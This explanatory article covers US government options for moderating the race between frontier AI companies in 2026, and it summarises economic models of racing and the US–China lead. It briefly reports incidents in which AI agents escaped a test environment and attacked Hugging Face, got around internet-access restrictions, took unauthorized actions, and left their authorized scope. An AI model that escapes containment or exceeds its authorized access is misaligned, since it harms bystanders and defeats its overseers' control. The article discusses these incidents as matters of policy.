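# Government moderation of competition between frontier AI companies in the United States

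## The companies, the government and the forms that moderation can take

A handful of competing American companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each has mostly chosen its own speed. In 2026, several of their chief executives said that the industry should develop more capable models more slowly than it could, a policy they call pacing, and one asked the federal government to help arrange it. That help could be as light as an antitrust agency explaining how it interprets existing law, or as heavy as the government merging the companies' work into one national project.

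### The competitors

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini through its Google DeepMind laboratory; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic are close in capability. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that their best public models tied at about 174 in late November 2026 on the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) confirms that those two models lead the index. OpenAI had led by 166 to 164 one release earlier, though *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found Anthropic ahead on software.

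Google and Meta do better when ordinary users are the judges. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report, ranks Google first in mid-November with 1527 points, Meta fourth with 1511 and Anthropic's best model fifth with 1506. The 21-point gap between Google and Anthropic means that users prefer Google's model about 53 times in 100. No OpenAI or xAI model made the top ten, so which company is ahead depends a good deal on the test. It also depends on the week, since Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November.

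Better models attract customers and capital, and capital buys the computing power that trains the next model. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion. For OpenAI, the figures are about $70 billion and $750 billion. Each company has promised to spend roughly eleven times its annualized revenue, which leaves little room for a period of weak sales. Anthropic has also answered to public shareholders since its stock market listing in November, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists talent among the things the companies race for.

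### Washington's four roles

The federal government deals with these companies in four capacities, the simplest of which is as a customer. Its departments, including the armed forces, buy AI models, and a buyer that large can write conditions into a contract or switch to a rival.

The federal government has regulated frontier AI intermittently. Khan (2026) describes a week in June in which the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, and a bipartisan draft bill circulated in the House. While Congress deliberated, the administration intervened model by model. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's two models.

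The government enforces antitrust law, through the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, to keep competitors independent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output.

The government also acts as guardian of the American lead over China, meaning the length of time by which American models are ahead of Chinese ones. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party subtitled its 2025 hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that if China led, "nothing else would matter". The companies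 helped to create this role. Transformer, in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that firms have used the arms-race argument since the mid-2010s to resist privacy law and antitrust reform. This history is a reason to check the argument rather than accept it from the companies, though it may still be right.

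These roles conflict over a slowdown. Officials who worry about safety might welcome an agreement between the companies to slow down, while antitrust lawyers in the same government had to challenge it and officials working on China policy saw it as an advantage for China.

### How a slowdown reached the agenda in 2026

In July 2026, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

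In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to outside experts cited by Nolan, the employees wanted neutral rules that apply to every company at the same time, with a way to verify compliance, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

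About six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement as his reasons. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could turn a similar incident into a catastrophe.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Anthropic had reported in June that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its own software. If a better model does such work faster, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the one after it. The process is "full" only when no human takes part. Amodei made the more modest claim that it "is starting to happen" across the industry, has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and could exceed people's ability to understand and control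 the results. The worry is greater if a model is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers intended, because it would then help to train its successor. If gains compound, a lead of a few months could also grow into a much longer one, so every company has more to lose by holding back first.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent assessors, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess models during training as well as afterwards. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step at once.
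2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei conceded that some of this is legally difficult, and in a footnote he raised government mediation or antitrust waivers.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach understandings with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

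He proposed that companies continue training but take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He did not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it reaches those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

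Within two days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all declared support for Amodei's proposal, but they had agreed to less than the headlines suggested. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, the one step that a company can take without its rivals. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought that the companies could work together on safety without any waiver, according to Business Today. Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax", although the White House later brokered a voluntary accord with the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis but asked why the industry should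 police itself at all, given that Amodei was proposing the pace while running the leading company.

### Degrees of intervention

In government-moderated rivalry, separate companies keep competing within limits that the government sets, brokers or permits. Karpf's question about who sets the pace is also a good way to sort the possible arrangements, so the table lists them from the least government control over pace to the most.

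| Arrangement | What the government does | Who decides the pace | Do the companies stay separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary antitrust enforcement | Challenges unlawful agreements between competitors | Each company for itself | Yes |
| Agency guidance | Explains how an agency means to enforce existing law | Each company for itself, with a clearer view of what joint work is safe | Yes |
| Brokered voluntary commitments | Brings companies together and secures promises | Each company, so far as it keeps its promise | Yes |
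| Antitrust exemption | Removes antitrust liability for defined conduct, by statute | The companies jointly, within the statute's terms | Yes, but they act as one on the exempted matter |
| Common rule in law | Puts one limit on development that binds every company | Congress or a regulator sets the ceiling; each company chooses its speed beneath it | Yes |
| Wartime-style direction | Ranks contracts, allocates materials, directs production | The president and the officials he appoints | In ownership, yes; in their main decisions, much less |
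| Single national project | Combines frontier development in one organisation | The government, through the project's leaders | No |

Ordinary enforcement is the baseline because it does not restrain racing. Each company sets its own pace and expects rivals to take any lead it gives up. A single national project falls outside moderation because it ends domestic rivalry. The five arrangements between these two all preserve rival companies, but they differ in more than strength. Guidance does not change the law, and a private plaintiff can still sue regardless of what an agency has announced. A brokered commitment does not cover companies that decline to sign.

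An exemption and a common rule both require Congress to act, but an exemption lets the companies agree on a limit among themselves, while under a common rule the government sets it. The American Conservative applies the word "cartel" to Amodei's whole programme, but the word fits an exemption far better than a common rule, because the members of a cartel choose their own restraints. The objection to a common rule is regulatory capture, meaning that incumbents may shape the rule for their own benefit, for instance by supporting requirements that only rich companies can afford.

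The Defense Production Act of 1950 still gives the president a legal basis for wartime-style direction of companies. It lets the president prioritize contracts, allocate materials and sponsor agreements between companies for national defense. Some writers call growing government control of this kind, without government ownership, "soft nationalization".

Real policy mixes these forms. In August, Siegler described a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and Hassabis's idea of a standards body that would test models across the industry. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that summer are harder to classify. Officials influenced when the two companies could release particular products, under what Nolan calls few rules and little transparency, and no limit applied to every company at once. That is closer to direction than to a common rule, and it means that if the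 government does not design a form of moderation, it may improvise one.

### Safer and slower

"Pacing" covers two aims, making companies safer and making them slower. A company becomes safer when a model of a given capability is less likely to do harm, for example because the company contains its tests better or outsiders check its safeguards. It becomes slower when more capable models arrive later than they otherwise would.

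Safety measures can be adopted with little delay. Astral Codex Ten, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, guesses that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a blogger's rough estimate, and it covers specific safety rules rather than a deliberate slowdown. Delay can also fail to improve safety. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. His present case for an extra year or two depends on developers using the time to advance alignment.

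Musk's distinction between research and release matters because withholding a finished model slows a company's customers but not its own research. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI told *Fortune* it had never intended to release. A rule about public release would not have reached that model, but evaluators inside the company or rules on containment during testing might have.

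Some rules can both improve safety and slow development. Holland & Knight imagine a checkpoint at which a developer whose model can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate must obtain specified safety certifications before going further. How much this slows developers depends on how long the certifications take. The outline for legislation that Amodei published in November treats the two aims separately, with provisions on speed apart from those on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators.

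The two aims, making companies safer and slowing them down, also call for different evidence. An evaluator with an employee's access can find out whether a company follows its own testing procedure. Speed is harder to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is, though he still prefers talk of pacing to talk of a pause. Holland & Knight advises that, under antitrust law, a court would view companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables very differently from companies that promise collectively to slow down. Guidance and voluntary commitments may therefore be enough to make companies safer, but a government that wants to slow them down will probably need an antitrust exemption, a common rule or something stronger.

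## Whether competition makes companies less careful

A government has reason to moderate the rivalry between frontier AI companies only if the companies, left to themselves, take more risk than they would choose together. The usual case for believing this is the racing argument, which has three premises:

1. Speed adds risk, because a company that builds more capable models sooner has had less time to learn how to make them safe.
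2. Rivals share the risk, because a catastrophe that starts at one company would ruin the others too.
3. The reward for leading is private. The company in front keeps the customers and capital that come with its position.

If all three conditions hold, each company moves faster than the companies would if they decided together. This can happen even if nobody is reckless, because a chief executive who understands the danger can still conclude that slowing down alone would give up the company's competitive position and make the world only a little safer.

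The formal version of the argument that competition makes companies less careful goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety precautions. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own choice alone, disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill in deciding the winner. Less obviously, the danger also rises when the teams know more about one another.

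For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest of 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody changed course. With practical countermeasures in place, five risks stayed above 10 percent. Competition was not one of them, so the experts apparently thought it easier to reduce than most of the other severe risks. However, the category covers races between states as well as companies, and the percentages are only the experts' estimates.

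### A model of three companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule, and why. Gan models three identical companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's computing power doubles every six months. The company divides it between serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so each company chooses only how to split the rest between serving customers and capability research.

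The danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI grows as models become more capable, and rapid jumps in capability add to it. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, and a year of it cuts the hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level, exposed to the danger of the models it already has. In Gan's baseline, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. The "value of a month", V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, so a V of 1 percent means a reduction of 0.01.

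If no catastrophe happens, every company keeps some basic value and one of them wins a commercial prize. Gan sets the prize at half of everything the companies have at stake (π in the paper). Arriving early makes a company more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

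Now suppose that one of N such companies considers finishing a month later than it could. Its reward would arrive a month later, which lowers the reward's value by the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25 percent. The company would also fall a month behind its rivals, so its chance of winning the prize would drop by κ × (1/N) × (N−1)/N, where κ measures how strongly speed affects the chance of winning. With three companies and Gan's κ of 0.075, the drop is about 1.7 percentage points. Given the size of the prize, that lost chance is worth κ(N−1)π/N, or 2.5 percent of what the company can expect to receive.

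In return, the company's own models become less dangerous. Those models produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the total falls by V/N. The company accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three companies, Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N−1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. A company acting alone will therefore delay another month only if doing so cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percent.

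Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together. The industry's hazard falls by the full V, no company's odds of winning the prize change, and the only loss is r. Companies choosing together would accept any month of delay worth at least 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of the threshold for a company that is racing.

Two forces account for the difference. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a company that slows down also makes its rivals safer but does not count their gain. This turns r into Nr and adds half a percentage point. The second is the contest for the prize, which adds the other 7.5 points. A head start is valuable to each company because it takes chances of winning away from the others, while the prize stays the same size.

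The table gives the outcomes that Gan calculated for several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
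| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule achieves its 6 percent by nearly stopping capability research, which is much more than most advocates of pacing have asked for. A rule that could add no more than a year would still leave a nearly even chance of catastrophe.

The number of companies matters because each new one gives the others another rival whose chances of winning they can take for themselves. The hurdle is 5.0 percent for two companies and 10.6 percent for four, and the four put all the compute they are not required to use for safety into capability research. Gan's baseline divides a fixed amount of hazard among the companies. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, companies may devote less to research as their number grows, but total risk still rose with the number of companies in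 every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

One company holding back alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the coordinated level of 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. The share is similar for milder restraint. If one company cuts to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do. A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, since each could gain by speeding up again. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

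Better safety research also reduces risk less than it could, because companies respond by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed. But the racing companies raised their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk fell only to 66 percent.

Gan found one way to slow the race without limiting how fast any company works. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each company's research would advance a shared frontier, and each would bear the full danger of that frontier. They would then all choose the pace they would have set by coordinating. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish, so the idea is more useful for understanding the race than as a policy.

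### What Gan's numbers rest on

The figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and that example consists of judgements. The paper is a preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output.

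Gan also did not measure the strength of the contest. The paper assumes that racing companies put half of their compute into capability research, then picks the κ that makes them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the required 8.3 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest. Gan therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a head start to explain racing at that speed, but whether it does is unknown.

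Even within the model, the share of the danger due to the contest is uncertain, because it depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes in effect gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that harm.

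The result is smaller but points the same way when the assumed danger is lower. When Gan assumed a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule cut it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the baseline. The racing hurdle fell to 1.7 percent a month, which was still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest explained 44 percent of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal, down from 65 percent in the baseline.

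If the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on the 50 percent speed that Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent for the danger, which is below that limit, though Gan argues that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an unconditional estimate. Companies still race in both cases. When the danger is that low, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push them past 50 percent. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and κ at its baseline value, they race at the 95 percent maximum.

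The first premise of the racing argument is easier to challenge. Delay reduces risk in the model only because companies keep learning about safety while they wait. Without that learning, a slower pace would only prolong the exposure to risk, and neither a single company nor all three together would choose it. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposals on the same grounds.

Two omissions affect what a government could learn from the result. The common rule in Gan's model maximizes the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers would lose by getting models later and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. The rule is therefore closer to a limit the companies would set for themselves than to one a regulator would set for the public. Each company in the model also chooses its research share once and keeps it, so none can respond to a rival's choice.

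### Rivals who can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. It considers two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen only if at least one company's models are ahead of safety knowledge, and it may become more likely as the gap grows. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

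Whether the companies race or pace depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single "effective hazard". If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), the companies race, and no agreement to pace can last, because the extra profit is worth more to them than the safety. If it is above (1−g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. The lower threshold compares both companies racing with both pacing, so it subtracts the harm each suffers from its rival's speed (β) from the gain it gets from its own (α). The upper threshold is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up all of α.

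One of their numerical examples lies in the middle range, with thresholds of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. Both companies would be better off if both paced. Yet a leader that slowed down against a rival determined to race would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. This difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both racing. In this range a government would only have to give each company good reason to expect that the other will slow down too, since pacing together is already in both companies' interests.

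In that range, companies can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race if anyone speeds up, but the threat works only if they notice in time. If a model stays hidden inside its company for a period L before release, a company that speeds up can build a lead of L(1−g) before its rival reacts. When L is long enough, that lead is worth having and pacing breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators who track internal models could shorten or remove the lag.

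This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information, because the teams in their model decide only once, so knowing a rival's position cannot help anyone enforce restraint. Companies that keep adjusting their decisions can respond if a rival abandons restraint, and they all know this.

The two models also appear to conflict over danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies do not race forever if the danger is great, while in Gan's they keep racing even at a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of this conflict arises because Gan fixed the racing speed in advance and inferred a reward large enough to produce it. With the reward held constant, more danger gives a company more reason to slow down in both models. The disagreement that matters for policy is therefore about how large companies think the danger is relative to what they expect to win.

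*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) stays closer to the older model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though the expected value to them of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

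The three authors are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company. If a company can credibly commit to caution, they expect its rivals to slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when the prize is large relative to what each company keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when it is relatively small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals, although a drastic one still draws some response.

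UChicago Harris also quotes Bueno de Mesquita on why an executive might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. He says a constraint that binds everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a request can be both sincere and self-interested. Some of the model's remedies could raise antitrust concerns, since they include having fewer competitors and giving the remaining ones more resources.

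### What companies did in 2026

Some of the best evidence for the racing argument comes from Anthropic, a company known for caution. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires of itself as its models improve. The new version dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

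In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes the company's pledge that month as conditional on every rival doing the same. OpenAI held that democratic governments must set the rules, not companies acting alone. Both statements fit the theory because neither company offered to slow down first.

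Yet companies did hold back that year when no law required it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training for its next products. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early September that Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause. The company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions.

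OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by late November.

These cases refute the crudest form of the racing argument, in which no company ever slows down. They are less of a problem for Gan's version, in which a company accepts delay when a month of it is valuable enough. Several of the pauses followed an incident that had just exposed a specific weakness, and a few weeks spent repairing a known weakness are worth more than a few weeks of general caution. An attack on another company also exposes the company responsible, but not its rivals, to lawsuits and investigations.

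Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research on its successors, a voluntary version of the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

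The sacrifice is modest by the standard of Gan's model. If a six-week delay in pretraining set back all later work by six weeks and rivals kept their pace, a company level with two others would have about a 31 percent chance of winning the prize, down from 33 percent. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. METR, which had access to internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would still make much more progress in a year than it did the year before, even if it lost six weeks.

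Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise doesn't show whether shareholders minded a slower pace, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding it. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, which listed slower progress than competitors among the risks.

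Tech Trenches makes a more serious objection. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But in the economic models, the value of one company's restraint depends on whether its rivals can see it and rely on it. A rival that cannot tell when Anthropic will resume has little reason to slow down in response.

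So far there is little sign that any did. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its training run. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they were not a response to it, but they show that a close competitor kept up its pace while Anthropic slowed part of its work.

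The incidents do not prove that competition made companies careless, since a monopolist could also have built a test environment that leaked. The evidence on conduct can show that companies consider their rivals' positions when they decide how cautious to be. But there is no frontier AI industry without rivalry to compare this one with, so the evidence cannot establish how cautious they would otherwise have been.

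### Competing on safety

All of these models treat rivalry as a source of danger, but some executives think it can make companies more careful. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks customers punish unsafe products, which gives every company a commercial reason to avoid making them. This is plausible for harms that customers can see and trace to a product, such as a coding tool that deletes their files. It is less plausible for AI models that no customer uses, such as the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, whose victim was a bystander. Customers also cannot punish a company for a catastrophe large enough to end the market, so commercial pressure is weakest against the harms that are the main concern of the racing argument.

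Amodei's version relies on employees more than on customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like pressures lead the others to copy it. Amodei writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

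OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators gives this some support. Amodei's other evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting. He does not claim that the mechanism eliminates the other kind of race, which he calls "very real". He also admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads them, but working to stay in the lead accelerates the whole field.

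Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this tension defeats the argument. By racing toward more powerful AI to set an example, Anthropic pushes its rivals both to race and to follow its example, which he still considers badly inadequate. By Amodei's own account, a company can also lead by example from second place, which weakens the reason for staying in front. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts it is a reliable signal, since job candidates may praise Anthropic's safety practices to fit in.

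The Race to the Top is also likely to work better for some kinds of care than for others. Recruits and journalists can see whether a company publishes risk reports or lets in outside assessors, and a rival can copy these practices without falling behind. They can rarely see how much of its compute a company devotes to the next model, and a rival that copied another company's restraint there would fall behind, as the racing argument describes. Amodei does not rely on the Race to the Top alone. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

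## Whether rivalry with China rules out a slowdown

A limit set in Washington could stop American companies from racing one another, but it would not bind their competitors in China. The Trump administration treats this as a decisive reason against a slowdown, and so do accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their objection has four premises:

1. China is close behind.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
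3. The United States could not recover a lead that it had lost.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger that speed adds.

The objection is strong because so much may depend on who leads. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a source of "decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Authoritarian governments could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. If there is even a modest chance that this is right, a few months could matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

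Frontier models may also be the only part of the contest where America is clearly ahead. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's strategy is "fast follow", which accepts being a year or two behind in models and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If China is better at using AI, the United States needs better models to compensate, and a slowdown would give away its main advantage. Washington could enforce a limit on American companies, but it has no way to check that Chinese companies are holding back. Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

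Amodei accepts much of this. In November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Unlike the administration, he thinks the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up.

### How far ahead American companies are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

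These figures measure different things. The British institute used cyber tasks to compare Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed American ones. Epoch's measure is broader but dates each model by its public release. ChinaTalk argues that using release dates understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The extra lead matters for policy because an unreleased model can already be speeding up its developer's research.

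The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller on some tests than on others. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a difference of 2.7 percent on the voting site Arena, down from 17 percent in 2023. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has topped Arena's coding ranking. Yet on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Voters comparing everyday answers may not notice a difference that is obvious on harder work.

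The gap may now be widening again. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could grow to as much as nine months, from three to six now, because China has less access to foreign computing power and American companies have made their models harder to copy. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The estimate is a forecast based on a few weeks of news, but it counts against the common assumption that China can only get closer.

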